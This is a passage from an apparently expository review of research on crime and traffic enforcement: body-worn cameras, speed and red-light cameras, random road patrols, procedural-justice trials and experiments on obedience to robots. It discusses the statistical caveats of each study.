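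Three-quarters of the operator's reports concerned drugs, yet violence fell and drug calls didn't. If people avoid an offence because they see others arrested for it, drug dealing should have fallen first. The researchers suggest that police attention to the dealers also prevented fights around them, and that a dealer's risk of arrest on any one day was still small.

Most of the operation's benefit seems to have ended when it stopped. In the following 11 weeks, disorder and violence across all hours were no lower than in the comparison areas. During the old patrol hours, violence was still about 50% lower, almost the same reduction as during the trial, but the numbers were too small to rule out chance (*p* = .13). Drug calls fell on the days of the week when the cars used to patrol, but they seem to have moved to nearby blocks.

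The trial can't show whether the operator or the cars made the difference, because every chosen area got both. The operator was also new to the job and may have been more alert than the regular staff. A larger trial could give some areas only the extra operator, some only the cars, some both and some neither. It could also put some officers in marked cars, which would show what visible police add to a quick response.

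### Cameras on officers

When an officer wears a camera, someone who can speak to people, stop them and penalise them is already there, so the question is what recording adds. The camera also records the officer's conduct, and most researchers have studied its effect on the officer more than its effect on the public.

Ariel, Farrar and Sutherland (2014) ran the first randomised trial of police body-worn cameras, reported in *The Effect of Police Body-Worn Cameras on Use of Force*. For a year they randomly assigned 988 patrol shifts in Rialto, a Californian city of about 100,000 people, to cameras or no cameras. Officers used force in 8 incidents during the 489 shifts with cameras and 17 during the 499 without, so force was about twice as frequent without them. The plausible range for that ratio is 0.91 to 4.78, which includes 1, meaning no difference.

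Officers in Rialto also had to tell people that they were filming, so the trial tested a camera together with a spoken notice. The notice alone might have calmed people.

The 54 officers worked shifts both with and without cameras, so habits from one could carry over to the other. Rialto had 67 force incidents in the year before the trial. At that rate, the shifts without cameras would have had about 34 incidents, twice as many as they actually had. Ariel and colleagues suggest that officers learned to behave as if they were on film. But officers write their own reports of force, and the chief of police managed the experiment, so the fall could also reflect other changes in the department or in what officers reported.

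The Washington, D.C. trial was much larger and assigned each officer to only one condition. Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, in *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, report that 1,189 officers received cameras and 1,035 did not. They followed both groups for at least seven months. Officers with cameras used force 74 more times per 1,000 officers a year, but the standard error was 87, so the difference is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Complaints, arrests for disorderly conduct and court outcomes didn't change significantly either.

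There are several possible reasons for the difference:

- **People may not notice the camera.** Several studies found that most people couldn't remember whether the officer they had met was wearing one, as Lum, Koper and colleagues (2020), in *Body‐worn cameras’ effects on police officers and citizen behavior*, note. The announcement in Rialto would have solved this problem.
- **Officers may switch cameras off.** Lum and colleagues found signs that cameras reduce force more where officers have little choice about recording. This doesn't explain Washington, where officers uploaded at least as many videos as expected on 98% of days in 2016.
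- **The effect may spread to officers without cameras.** In Washington, about a third of calls involved both kinds of officer. But if cameras had changed everyone's behaviour, force and complaints should have fallen across the department when they arrived, and they didn't.
- **Other cameras may already be there.** People in Washington often film the police on their phones. Yokum and colleagues looked separately at force used at night, when fewer people are filming, and still found no effect.

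A seven-site trial gives some evidence on the first explanation. In *Contagious Accountability*, Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues asked police forces in Britain and the United States to follow the Rialto procedure. Complaints fell by 93% from the year before, but there was no significant difference between shifts with and without cameras. The researchers think that accountability spread from shifts with cameras to shifts without them. The fall could also have another cause. One of the seven sites, with 988 shifts and 54 frontline officers, is evidently Rialto. *Wearing body cameras increases assaults against officers*, a report on another multi-site trial, found no overall reduction in force. Chance is therefore a serious explanation for the Rialto result, which is based on 25 incidents.

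### Do drivers obey more readily on camera?

Force and complaints are indirect measures of whether people do what an officer asks. Demir, Apel and Braga (2020), in *Effects of police body-worn cameras on citizen compliance and cooperation*, measured this more directly by surveying drivers after routine checkpoint stops. Drivers stopped by officers with cameras agreed more strongly that they would follow police directions, obey traffic laws and help the police. CrimeSolutions reports that the study ran for 22 days in the Turkish province of Eskisehir. Assignment was quasi-random, which is weaker than random assignment.

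Drivers who met officers with cameras were more willing to comply, almost entirely because they felt more fairly treated. Fair treatment by an authority, known as procedural justice, includes listening, neutrality, respect and explaining decisions. The camera may have worked mainly by making the officer more polite, an effect that a speaker and a camera on a pole couldn't reproduce.

The drivers only said that they would comply. Nobody checked whether they then kept to the speed limit, and some may have given the answer they thought the police wanted. The stops may also have combined the camera with an announcement, as in Rialto. Demir and Kule (2020) state in a companion paper, *The effect of body-worn cameras on satisfaction and general perceptions of police*, that officers told the drivers in the camera group about the filming. In that paper's sample, 624 of 860 drivers agreed to answer,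 and the rest may have been less happy with the stop.

### The pooled evidence on body cameras

Lum and colleagues pooled 30 studies of body cameras. Complaints against officers were 16.6% lower with cameras (plausible range 0.7% to 30%), but it is unclear whether officers behaved better or people became less willing to complain. Use of force was 6.8% lower, but the plausible range ran from 19.5% lower to 7.9% higher, so the difference could be chance. Resistance to officers and assaults on them were 15.9% higher, which could also be chance. One proposed explanation for such an increase is that officers hesitate to take control when they worry about how they look on film.

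Recordings could still help to convict people afterwards. The College of Policing's *Body-worn cameras* (2021, updated October 2026) summarises a second review of 12 studies, which found no significant effect on charges, guilty pleas or convictions. In most of the studies, it was unclear whether prosecutors had used the footage, so a weak result might mean that the video was unhelpful or that nobody watched it.

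Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings*, pooled 18 American studies of reforms meant to reduce police use of force, 10 of them on body cameras. Force was 11% lower and complaints 18% lower after reform, but neither fall was statistically significant. These figures include training and other policies, so they don't estimate the effect of cameras alone. In two randomised trials of cameras among officers who had volunteered, force and complaints together fell by 31%, but this didn't differ significantly from the results of the other studies.

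### When software watches every feed

Software can watch all 146 of Newark's cameras at once without getting tired, so it addresses the step where most signals stopped. Extending the invented figures for the fight shows how much that might help.

| System | Someone notices | Someone reports it | Car arrives in time | Chance that an officer reaches the fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator and ordinary dispatch | 20% | 50% | 25% | 2.5% |
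| Perfect software and ordinary dispatch | 100% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Operator with cars waiting | 20% | 100% | 75% | 15% |
| Perfect software with cars waiting | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% |

With these numbers, adding perfect software helps about as much as adding two idle patrol cars, and adding both helps far more than adding either alone. Without more cars, the software could make the queue longer, because it would keep reporting the kind of incidents that Newark's operators left out when they expected nobody to come in time.

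Real software also makes mistakes. Suppose that it checks each camera once an hour, that one check in 1,000 contains a fight, and that the software recognises 95% of fights but also raises an alarm on 1% of harmless scenes. In a day, 146 cameras give 3,504 checks. The software would find about 3 fights and raise about 35 false alarms, so only about one alert in 12 would be real. Reviewing 38 short clips a day would be much easier for an operator than watching 73 screens. If every alert went straight to the patrol cars, however, most of the officers' trips would be for false alarms, and they might question people who had done nothing wrong.

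Such accuracy figures measure what the software recognises, not whether it changes anyone's behaviour. Detecting more offences may not reduce them. When Newark added an extra operator, detections rose from 4 to 74 and most concerned drugs, yet drug calls didn't fall. To test the software's effect on behaviour, a city could randomly choose some camera areas for automatic alerts, keep the number of patrol cars the same everywhere, and compare calls from the public. Counting alerts instead would make the areas with the software look worse, because it would record offences that nobody had reported before.

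Software that reviews body-camera footage faces fewer obstacles. The police department knows which officer it is watching, and a supervisor can speak to him the next day without sending a car. Jefferys and colleagues name two such tools, Truleo and TrustStat, and recommend automated processing to measure how officers treat people without hours of manual viewing. A department could also use the results to coach or discipline officers. To learn whether that improves their conduct, it would need to compare them with officers whose scores their supervisors never see.

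## Fines issued by machines

Like a street camera, a speed camera can't physically intervene, but it doesn't depend on an officer arriving in time because it records enough evidence for an authority to fine the car's owner weeks later.

### From sensor to letter

According to *Do Speed Cameras Save Lives?* (Tang, 2017), most fixed speed cameras in Britain use radar and some use strips in the road. When a car exceeds a set speed, the sensor triggers the camera, which photographs the car and its number plate. Several photographs show how far the car moved past white lines on the road, which gives a second measurement of its speed if the owner disputes the first. Most British cameras photograph the car from behind to avoid dazzling the driver, so they don't show who was driving. Once someone has reviewed the evidence, the authority sends a notice to the registered owner, who can pay or challenge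 it.

Average-speed cameras read each car's plate at both ends of a stretch of road and divide the distance by the time. Říčany, a town outside Prague, has used them on five commuter roads since 2014. The economists Dušek and Traxler analysed the town's records in *Swiftness and Delay of Punishment* (2024).

| Step in Říčany | Average time |
|---|---|
| Cameras measure the speed and read the plate | Seconds |
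| Staff process the offence and send a ticket | 24 days |
| The ticket reaches the owner | 5 days |
| The owner must pay | Within 15 days of delivery |

The payment deadline fell about six weeks after the offence. The fine for a minor offence was 900 Czech crowns (about $40), but an owner who missed the deadline could owe up to 5,000 crowns.

Cars exceeded the limit on 13.5% of recorded rides past the camera, but only about one speeding ride in 45 (0.3% of all rides) led to a ticket, because the town ignored anything less than 14 km/h over the limit. Rides above that threshold almost always led to one.

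### What drivers learn from a ticket

In Říčany, drivers were ticketed at 14 km/h over the limit but not at 13, and they didn't know this threshold. *Learning from Law Enforcement* (Dušek and Traxler, 2020) compared cars on either side of it, whose drivers had behaved almost identically. A ticket cut the share of rides above the limit from 30% to 20% and the chance of another ticket by 70%. The change lasted at least two years and extended to the town's other camera zones.

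Fines more than doubled, from about $40 to $85, at a second threshold of 23 km/h over the limit, but on average the larger fine had no significant additional effect. After drivers received a ticket, most of the rides that changed moved to just below the limit rather than to 13 km/h over it, as if drivers had concluded that the town enforced the limit itself. Publishing the threshold might weaken this effect.

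City programmes usually report a simpler figure, the share of fined owners who are never fined again. It was 65% in San Francisco, counting warnings as well as fines, and 51% of vehicles in Oakland. These figures can't show that fines work, because some of those drivers would have slowed down anyway and others would never have passed a camera again.

Many scholars share Beccaria's view that punishment works better when it comes quickly. In a survey by Dušek and Traxler, 48% of crime researchers said that the swiftness of punishment plays a major role in deterrence. To test this, the economists had the town's software randomise the order in which staff processed 11,250 tickets. Staff sent some within four days and most of the rest two to four weeks after the offence. Earlier backlogs had delayed some tickets by up to three months. Drivers were 34% to 44% less likely to speed after a ticket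 arrived, and the study found no reliable difference between prompt and late tickets.

A late ticket still postpones the improvement. Suppose a commuter passes a camera twice each working day and speeds on 30% of trips. In the four weeks before her ticket arrives, she speeds on 12 of 40 trips. If an immediate ticket had cut her rate to 20%, she would have sped on 8.

When the town took four weeks or more to send a ticket, the delay also reduced on-time payment by 7% to 9%, perhaps because owners doubted that such a slow office would pursue them. The experiment compared delays of days with delays of weeks, so it can't show whether a roadside fine within minutes of the offence would teach drivers more.

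### Crashes near a fixed camera

The College of Policing's *Speed cameras* summarises a review of 51 studies. At sites with cameras, average speeds were 7% lower, the share of vehicles over the limit was 52% lower, and there were 19% fewer collisions and 21% fewer severe or fatal collisions.

Authorities tend to put cameras where many people have recently crashed, which makes these figures hard to interpret. Britain's rules set a threshold of at least four fatal or serious collisions per kilometre in the previous three years. Some sites that qualified had merely been unlucky and would have improved without a camera, an effect called regression to the mean. Høye (2014), in *Speed cameras, section control, and kangaroo jumps*, pooled 63 estimates and found about 20% fewer crashes with cameras. Fatal crashes fell by 51%, but Høye warns that regression to the mean may have inflated that figure.

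Tang tried to avoid the problem by comparing sites that had just received a camera with sites that would get one later. The data covered 2,548 British cameras. Within 500 metres of a new camera, accidents fell by 17% to 39% and deaths by 58% to 68%, depending on the statistical model.

This comparison may still overstate the cameras' effect, because sites that got a camera later may have had their unlucky years just as the earlier sites were returning to normal. When Tang added 694 places that met the accident criteria but never received a camera, the estimated fall in accidents shrank from 22% to 9%, and the fall in deaths from 64% to 53%. Tang considers these places a poor comparison, because authorities may have passed them over when they expected accidents there to subside. Both objections are reasonable, so the true fall in accidents could lie anywhere between 9% and 22%.

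Tang's estimate that 1,000 more cameras would save 190 lives a year is almost certainly too high, because it used only sites with at least one death during the study. Across all the sites, there were about 0.1 deaths per kilometre a year before the cameras, or about 100 a year for 1,000 sites. Even preventing all of those deaths would save fewer than 190 lives, and a 60% reduction would save about 60.

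### Braking for the camera and speeding up after it

Fixed cameras reduce accidents only over a short distance. Tang found the largest reductions close to the camera, none beyond 700 metres and a slight rise in accidents beyond 1.5 kilometres. Drivers may brake when they see the camera and accelerate once they have passed it, which researchers call kangaroo driving. *Speed cameras lower speeds and prevent crashes, new research confirms* (McCahill, 2024) describes a study in Curitiba, Brazil, in which researchers recorded 13 drivers on 116 trips past 16 cameras and saw them slow down as they approached.

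Kangaroo driving, in which drivers slow down at a camera and speed up after it, seems to limit the benefit of cameras more than it causes harm. Høye pooled studies and found signs of it, but no adverse effect on speeds or crashes. *Adaptation of Road Users to Fixed-Location Speed Enforcement Cameras* reports that speeds on a ring road in Helsinki fell by about 10 km/h at the cameras and about 5 km/h at most places without one, but that drivers gradually went back to higher speeds. By contrast, Tang found that cameras in Britain prevented more accidents as the years passed, perhaps because drivers who knew where the cameras were no longer braked suddenly.

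Average-speed cameras remove most of the reward for kangaroo driving. On a 10-kilometre stretch with a limit of 100 km/h, a driver must take at least six minutes. If he covers the first half at 130 km/h, he has to average 81 km/h over the second half, so he arrives no earlier than someone who kept to the limit.

The results fit this reasoning. Høye's pooled estimate, based on only four studies, was 30% fewer crashes and 56% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. The RAC Foundation's *Effectiveness of average speed cameras in Great Britain* (2016) reports a 36% fall in fatal and serious collisions after allowing for natural variation and overall trends. Collisions causing any injury fell by 16%. On municipal roads in the Belgian province of Limburg, accidents fell by 38% compared with similar roads without the cameras, according to newmobility.news' *Average speed checks in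 Limburg reduce accidents by 38%* (2025).

### Red-light cameras

A red-light camera can prevent side-on crashes in the junction by deterring drivers from running the light, but it can also cause rear-end crashes when drivers brake hard to avoid a fine.

Houston's voters ended the city's camera programme in a referendum, which provided a good test of the cameras' effects. *Criminal Deterrence when there are Offsetting Risks* (Gallagher and Fisher, 2017) used 12 years of police accident records and found that the cameras had changed the mix of accidents, but found no evidence that they had reduced the total number of accidents or injuries.

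Houston's police, by contrast, found that total crashes at the former camera sites were 116% higher in 2010–2014 than in the four previous years, and major crashes were 84% higher, according to CityLab's *Why Red Light Cameras Have Big Safety Benefits But Little Support* (2015). But a before-and-after count at these sites can't separate the effect of removing the cameras from a citywide rise in crashes.

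Other evidence favours the cameras. Elliott and Broughton's review for London's transport authority, *How methods and levels of policing affect road casualty rates* (2005), estimates that cameras reduce injury accidents by 25% to 30%. A researcher said in a Miami Herald article (2026) that fatal crashes at junctions with traffic lights rose in some large American cities after they switched off their cameras. Cameras probably help most where side-on crashes are common. Gallagher made the same point to the American Economic Association, but would prefer cities to redesign dangerous junctions, for example as roundabouts.

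### An officer who might be anywhere

Imagine a 100-kilometre road where the fine for speeding is £100 and a driver values speeding at 50p per kilometre. One authority puts a camera on a single fixed kilometre. Another sends an officer to a kilometre chosen at random each day. Both the camera and the officer fine every speeding driver on their kilometre, so the risk of a fine, averaged over the road, is 1% per kilometre under either policy.

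| What the driver knows | With the camera | With the officer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the enforcement | Speeds all the way and is fined once | Speeds all the way and is fined once |
| That enforcement exists, but not where | Expects to lose £1 per kilometre, so never speeds | Expects to lose £1 per kilometre, so never speeds |
| Exactly where it is | Speeds for 99 km without a fine | Speeds for 99 km without a fine |

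The two columns are the same, so the comparison depends on which row describes most drivers. A camera stays in one place, so regular drivers soon learn where it is and end up in the bottom row. The officer moves every day, which keeps them in the middle row unless other drivers or a phone app tell them where he is. A driver who values speeding more, say at £2 per kilometre, will ignore the officer's 1% risk but still slow down at a camera he knows about. A fixed camera therefore suits a single dangerous bend or a school, and a roaming officer suits a long road with crashes spread along it.

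The Australian state of Queensland tried random placement on a large scale in the 1990s. Under its Random Road Watch program, police divided each station's roads into sections and the week into blocks of time, then used a random timetable to decide where officers would park a marked car for about two hours. Elliott and Broughton cite a calculation that each section received only about four hours of enforcement a year.

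A driver had about a 1 in 1,640 chance of finding an officer in any one section between 6 a.m. and midnight, the hours the programme covered. With a £100 fine, the expected cost of speeding there would be about 6p, too little to deter the driver in the example if he knew the odds. But someone who drove through 20 sections a day would see a parked police car about once every 82 days, often enough to remember it. Elliott and Broughton argue that random placement works by raising the risk drivers perceive while the real risk hardly changes.

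*Evaluation of the Queensland Random Road Watch Program* (Newstead, Cameron and Leggett, 1999) estimates that the programme reduced crashes by 11% overall and fatal crashes outside Brisbane by 31%. The effect grew over three years, whereas that of the Philadelphia foot patrols weakened within months. Leggett's *Using Police Enforcement to Prevent Road Crashes* reports that six such programmes in Australia and New Zealand reduced serious crashes by an average of 32%. At that time, Queensland's programme took about 0.5% of officers' time in the regions that used it.

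Leggett also compared Tasmania's programme with speed cameras in the state of Victoria. Relative to the number of expected crashes, Tasmania had 19 times as many enforcement sites, while Victoria issued 21 times as many tickets. Leggett estimates that the random patrols prevented a larger share of crashes than the cameras and returned more for their cost. But Leggett worked for Queensland's transport department, and these evaluations are weaker than randomised trials because the timetables were random but the choice of roads was not.

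The distances give some independent support. In two American studies of randomly placed police cars, drivers kept their speed down for about 14 miles (22 km) past the car, compared with 1.5 to 5 miles in most other studies of stationary police. Elliott and Broughton estimate that even ordinary police enforcement had an effect over at least five times the distance that a camera did.

Cameras seem to reduce accidents more than police do at the enforcement site. A pooled analysis reported by the Dutch road-safety institute SWOV found 34% fewer accidents with visible fixed cameras. Accidents fell by 11% with stationary, visible police, but that drop could be due to chance. Police may also need to stop many offenders before drivers notice. In an experiment that Elliott and Broughton describe, police stopped one speeding driver in 100, one in 25 or one in 6. Only the highest rate clearly lowered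 speeds, from 125 to 120 km/h in the left lane.

Like police patrols, cameras can be hard for drivers to predict. When police in one region of New Zealand began to operate cameras from hidden, unmarked cars, injury accidents fell by an estimated 22% at the enforcement sites and by 11% on all the region's open roads. Police also caught many more drivers than before and publicised the trial heavily, so the fall may not be due to hiding the cameras. *Evaluations of Speed Camera Interventions Can Deliver a Wide Range of Outcomes* reports that fixed cameras in New South Wales brought a larger percentage fall in deaths than a statewide programme of mobile cameras, but that the mobile cameras saved more lives because they covered more of the road network.

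Queensland police cut their time on road safety enforcement from 890,728 hours in 2019 to 478,143 in 2024, while annual road deaths rose from 220 to 302, according to ABC News (2026). The cut may have contributed, but some rise was likely anyway because road deaths were at a record low in 2019, and the state also gained at least half a million licensed drivers. The Queensland Government has announced more average-speed cameras, which would restore some of the enforcement without officers on the roads.

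### New city programmes and cameras that use AI

San Francisco started California's first speed-camera programme in March 2025. A state law limits the city to 33 locations and requires it to publish them. Fines start at $50 for driving 11 mph over the limit, and the registered owner pays, whoever was driving (Leng and Hornbostel, *Speed Safety Camera Program One Year Review*, 2026). The share of drivers going at least 10 mph over the limit at the camera sites fell from 11% to 2%, according to *One Year in, Speeding is Down by 79%* (2026) by the city's transport agency, SFMTA.

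Oakland, across the bay, began using speed cameras in January 2026. By the summer, 70% fewer vehicles were going at least 11 mph over the limit at the cameras, according to a six-month report from the city's transport department (OakDOT), *Oakland Speed Safety Cameras* (2026). Part of the improvement came before the city installed any cameras. Speeds were already lower in 2025, after it had announced the locations. Drivers may have responded to the announcement, or traffic may have been slowing for another reason.

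San Francisco and Oakland both measured speeds with tubes laid across the road. This avoids the main weakness of ticket counts, which can change even when drivers' speeds don't. San Francisco issued more tickets in early 2026 partly because its cameras had become better at spotting speeding cars, and Oakland issued far fewer for a month because its contractor didn't have enough staff to process them. But neither city compared the camera sites with similar streets elsewhere, so the figures can't show whether speeds fell across the city or only where drivers knew they had to slow down.

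Newer cameras use software to detect other offences, including holding a phone and not wearing a seat belt. In a typical system, the camera photographs the driver through the windscreen, software picks out images that seem to show an offence, and a person checks them before the authority sends a fine. This check matters more than it does for speeding, where the camera records a number, because someone has to interpret the picture. For example, a dark object in the driver's hand could be a phone or a wallet.

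Cheng, Dong and Pang (2025), in *Automated Enforcement and Traffic Safety*, studied cameras in a large Chinese city that use machine learning to detect many kinds of violation and record video continuously. Accidents near these cameras fell and stayed lower, compared with junctions that had no cameras or only conventional ones. Cheng, Dong and Pang attribute part of the effect to better detection. But the comparison measures the combined effect of the cameras' features, so it can't show how much detecting any one offence contributed.

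### What happens without the roadside stop

A camera fine avoids the argument, car search or use of force that a roadside stop can lead to. *Can speed cameras make streets safer?* (2025), a study of New York City, notes that many cities adopted cameras to make roads safer without expanding police contact. Cameras also remove the officer's chance to treat one driver more leniently than another.

A camera that photographs a drunk driver at 120 km/h does nothing to stop him from driving on, whereas an officer could take him off the road. Leggett points out that getting a police car to the roadside is the main cost of a patrol, so officers should use the visit to check for several offences. They can test a driver's breath, look for unfastened seat belts, weigh a lorry that looks overloaded or notice stolen goods. AI cameras can do some of these checks, but they can't smell alcohol.

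Where the law fines the car's owner, the person who pays may not be the one whose driving needs to change. If a son speeds in his mother's car, she receives the letter weeks later and has to persuade him to slow down, whereas an officer would have spoken to him directly.

An officer can also let off a driver who is rushing a sick child to hospital, while the person who reviews a camera's photographs sees only a car and its speed. Such discretion also has drawbacks. Dušek and Traxler cite an American study by Goncalves and Mello in which drivers who received more lenient fines reoffended more and were more likely to have an accident. Both kinds of enforcement can produce wrongful fines, but a driver stopped at the roadside can explain himself before the officer writes the ticket.

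## Warnings and orders from officers and from robots

An enforcer that can speak can pick out one person, tell him what to do and wait for an answer. He may obey because the order reminds him of the rule, embarrasses him in front of others or carries a threat. He may also obey because the officer treats him fairly, a possibility that has especially interested criminologists.

### How fair treatment might lead to obedience

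The psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed people in Chicago in the 1980s about their dealings with the police and the courts. He concluded that people obey the law mostly because they see the authorities as legitimate, meaning that they have the right to tell people what to do, and less because they fear punishment. People's view of the authorities depended more on whether they felt fairly treated than on whether a decision had gone their way.

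Procedural justice is possible even at a roadside breath test. An officer can let the driver speak, tell him that she is stopping cars at random, talk to him politely and explain why the test matters, all without changing the result.

This produces obedience only if the driver notices the fair treatment, comes to see the police as more legitimate because of it, and then obeys a rule he would otherwise have broken. Unlike deterrence, the effect shouldn't depend on how likely he thinks he is to be caught, so it could last on roads where he never meets an officer.

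But each step affects fewer people than the one before. Suppose, using invented figures, that a new way of talking makes 20 more drivers in every 100 feel fairly treated. If five of those 20 come to see the police as more legitimate, and one of those five obeys a rule he would otherwise have broken, the new approach has changed the behaviour of one driver in 100. A trial that surveyed a few hundred drivers in each group would easily detect the change in how they felt but almost certainly miss the change in what they did.

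### Trials in Queensland, Scotland and three American cities

Lorraine Mazerolle and her colleagues ran the first randomised trial of the idea on roads around Brisbane in Queensland, Australia, in 2009 and 2010. Police there stop drivers at random to test their breath. The researchers randomly chose which of 60 roadside operations would use a new script.

In an ordinary stop, the officer said little beyond the instructions for the test, and the driver left after about 25 seconds. Officers with the script told drivers that the stops were random and that officers hated having to tell families about deaths on the road. They also asked which local problems the police should deal with, and thanked the drivers. This took about a minute and a half.

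Every driver received a questionnaire to post back, and about 13% returned it. Drivers who had heard the script were about a quarter more likely to say that their views on drinking and driving had changed. They were also slightly more satisfied (by 0.18 standard deviations) and reported slightly more compliance (by 0.07). A difference of 0.07 means that a randomly chosen driver from the script group would report more compliance than one from the other group about 52% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

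The result is evidence that a minute of conversation can change how people feel about a stop, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they obey. Almost all drivers blow into the device anyway, so the script could do little to improve compliance at the roadside, and the questionnaire couldn't show whether the drivers later drank less before driving.

Sarah MacQueen and Ben Bradford tried a similar approach in Scotland over the winter of 2013–14. They paired 20 road policing units and randomly chose one in each pair to change its stops. Officers in those units received a list of messages to work into the conversation and a leaflet to give to drivers. About 800 drivers returned a questionnaire. After the change, drivers' satisfaction and their trust in the officers who had stopped them fell relative to the other units. Their general view of the police didn't improve.

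MacQueen and Bradford then looked into what had gone wrong. Many officers hadn't understood the purpose of the trial, and some felt that their own managers were treating them unfairly. Scotland had merged its eight police forces into one a few months earlier. Another possible reason is that Scottish officers already talked to drivers, whereas the Brisbane stops had been almost mechanical before the new approach. A list of messages may have made the Scottish officers' conversations less natural.

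David Weisburd and his colleagues reported a larger test in 2022, at 120 hot spots in Houston, Tucson and Cambridge, Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 28 officers to a five-day course in procedural justice or to a standard group that did not take it, and randomly divided the hot spots between the two groups. Observers who went out with the officers found that the trained ones treated people more fairly. The trained officers also made many fewer arrests, and recorded crime fell by 14% at their hot spots relative to the others.

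This supports only part of the theory. Residents near the trained officers were less likely to think that the police harassed people or used unnecessary force, but they didn't rate the police as significantly fairer or more legitimate. If legitimacy, the theory's middle step, didn't rise, it can't explain the fall in crime. The trained officers made fewer arrests, which may have given them more time on the street, and they may also have recorded fewer of the offences that only police notice.

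Daniel Nagin, one of the criminologists behind the sentinel model, and Cody Telep reviewed the research on procedural justice in 2017. They accepted that people who feel fairly treated tend to say they obey the law, but found little evidence that the treatment causes the obedience. Someone who already respects the police may be more polite at a stop, be treated more politely in return and remember it more kindly. The National Academies' 2018 report on proactive policing also found too little evidence to say whether fair treatment makes people cooperate. The trials do little to weaken this objection. Officers still have good reason to treat people fairly, because people deserve it and the hot-spot trial gives no sign that it increases crime.

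### Robots that tell people to keep working

A robot could recite the Queensland script perfectly to every driver, but most experiments with robots have tested something closer to a bare order. They are modeled on experiments the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran in the early 1960s, in which many people gave a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks because an experimenter told them to continue.

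Derek Cormier and his colleagues at the University of Manitoba replaced the shocks with a tedious task in 2013. Participants changed the extensions of computer files by hand, in batches that kept growing. When they wanted to stop, the experimenter, either a person or a small humanoid robot, urged them to continue. When the session ended after 80 minutes, 86% of participants with the human experimenter were still working, compared with 46% of those with the robot. Only 27 people took part, so these percentages are rough.

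Konrad Maj and three colleagues ran a similar study in Poland with Pepper, a humanoid robot on wheels. Pepper or a human experimenter encouraged participants to continue when, for example, they stopped working for more than ten seconds. According to SWPS University, where the study took place, 63% obeyed the robot and 75% obeyed the person.

The gap is much narrower than in 2013, but this doesn't show that robots have gained authority since then. The two studies used different robots in different countries, and the human experimenter also did worse in the later one. A study would also need about 230 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 12 percentage points.

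The amount of work differed more than the rate of obedience. People supervised by a human changed 355 files on average, and those supervised by the robot changed 224. The average time per file was 23 seconds with the human and 82 seconds with the robot. A few very slow people probably account for much of the difference in time, because the robot's group would have changed only about 100 files if everyone had slowed down that much. A person can obey an order to continue while doing very little, which matters for employers who want a machine to supervise staff.

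A robot might have more authority in the room than on a screen. Haring, Satterfield and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* by having participants search low-resolution radar images. When participants asked to stop, a "coach" urged them to keep practising. The coach was a person, a small humanoid robot or a disguised robot vacuum cleaner, either beside the participant or on live video. The human coach was one of the researchers and, like the robots, used only scripted sentences.

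People kept working for a robot for up to 11 minutes, but they obeyed it less than they obeyed a person. The robot's body and its resemblance to a human had only weak effects. A second study added another robot and found the same pattern among people used to a strict chain of command.

The first study analysed only 60 participants, ten for each combination of coach and location, so it compared the room with the screen using 30 people in each group. A study of that size would miss a medium-sized effect about half the time. An earlier experiment that Haring and colleagues cite did find that people were more likely to carry out an unusual request when the robot was physically present. But Chang, Rea and colleagues report in *Designing Authoritative Presence in Social Robots* that a follow-up to the 2013 file study found no significant effect of the robot's body, or of how autonomous it seemed.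 Physical presence may matter more when a request is strange enough to make people doubt that they have understood it, but these studies didn't test that explanation.

The live video also differs from a camera that only records, because the coach could respond to the participant. The comparison therefore changed only where the enforcer was. If location really has only a weak effect, a screen and a loudspeaker could provide much of what a speaking enforcer adds.

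### Robots that approach strangers

Many people who agree to take part in a laboratory study feel that they owe the researchers some cooperation, but people in a shopping mall have made no such agreement with a robot. *Study on Design of Robot-Induced Social Interactions* (Mizumaru, 2023) describes an early test in which a robot approached someone who was smoking while walking and asked them to follow the smoking ban. The smoker glanced at it and walked on, still smoking.

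Mizumaru then studied how a guard with nine and a half years of experience approached people. The guard waited in a mall corridor while 12 hired participants walked past, pretending either to smoke or to be lost. He made 24 approaches in each situation. He walked towards the smokers faster, at 1.31 metres per second compared with 1.13 for people who seemed lost. In 17 of the 24 smoking cases, he also turned sharply at the last moment and cut in front of the smoker. When one smoker kept going, he walked just ahead and went on talking. He never cut in front of someone who seemed lost, and he told Mizumaru that he hadn't been aware of the difference.

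The robot needed special hardware to copy the guard's method. An ordinary wheeled robot can't turn sharply enough to cut in, and many are slower than the guard. Mizumaru mounted a humanoid upper body on a base that can roll in any direction at up to 1.5 metres per second. The robot then used either the guard's method or the friendly one to approach pedestrians who were looking at their phones while walking. Significantly more people stopped using their phones when the robot used the guard's method, as *Stop Doing it! Approaching Strategy for a Robot to Admonish Pedestrians* (2019) also reports.

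The model was based on a single guard. The test compared two whole styles of approach, so it can't show whether the speed or the cutting in made the difference. A walker who finds a robot in his path also has to look up from his phone to avoid it. Some of those who seemed to obey may only have been avoiding a collision, in which case part of the warning's apparent effect came from the robot's physical presence.

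On two Sundays, researchers in Sydney had a PR2, a large two-armed robot, guard one exit of a public building. It told people in a deep voice that the exit was closed and that they should use the other one, 30 metres away. The researchers recruited nobody beforehand, because they didn't want people to obey the robot out of a sense of duty to an experimenter.

In the milder version, the robot spoke, followed people with its gaze and held a sign saying that the exit was closed. In the more aggressive version, it had no sign, but it grew taller and opened its arms when someone kept coming. The arms opened faster if the person approached faster.

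| Robot's behaviour | People who followed its instruction | Average rating of aggression, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Voice, gaze and sign | 29 of 37 (78%) | 1.73 |
| Voice, gaze, rising body and open arms | 29 of 48 (60%) | 2.35 |

The more aggressive robot persuaded fewer people, although the difference could be chance (*p* ≈ .08). In that robot's group, those who obeyed and those who didn't found it about equally aggressive. The researchers suggest that people who feel pushed may do the opposite to regain control, and that those who obeyed did so out of trust.

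The missing sign is a simpler explanation. A sign on a closed door usually comes from whoever runs the building, so it may have made the robot's claim more believable. The researchers also ran the versions one after the other instead of randomly assigning people to them. The robot couldn't block the door in either version, because its base stayed still, its arms stopped moving when anyone came close, and people had room to walk round it and press the exit button.

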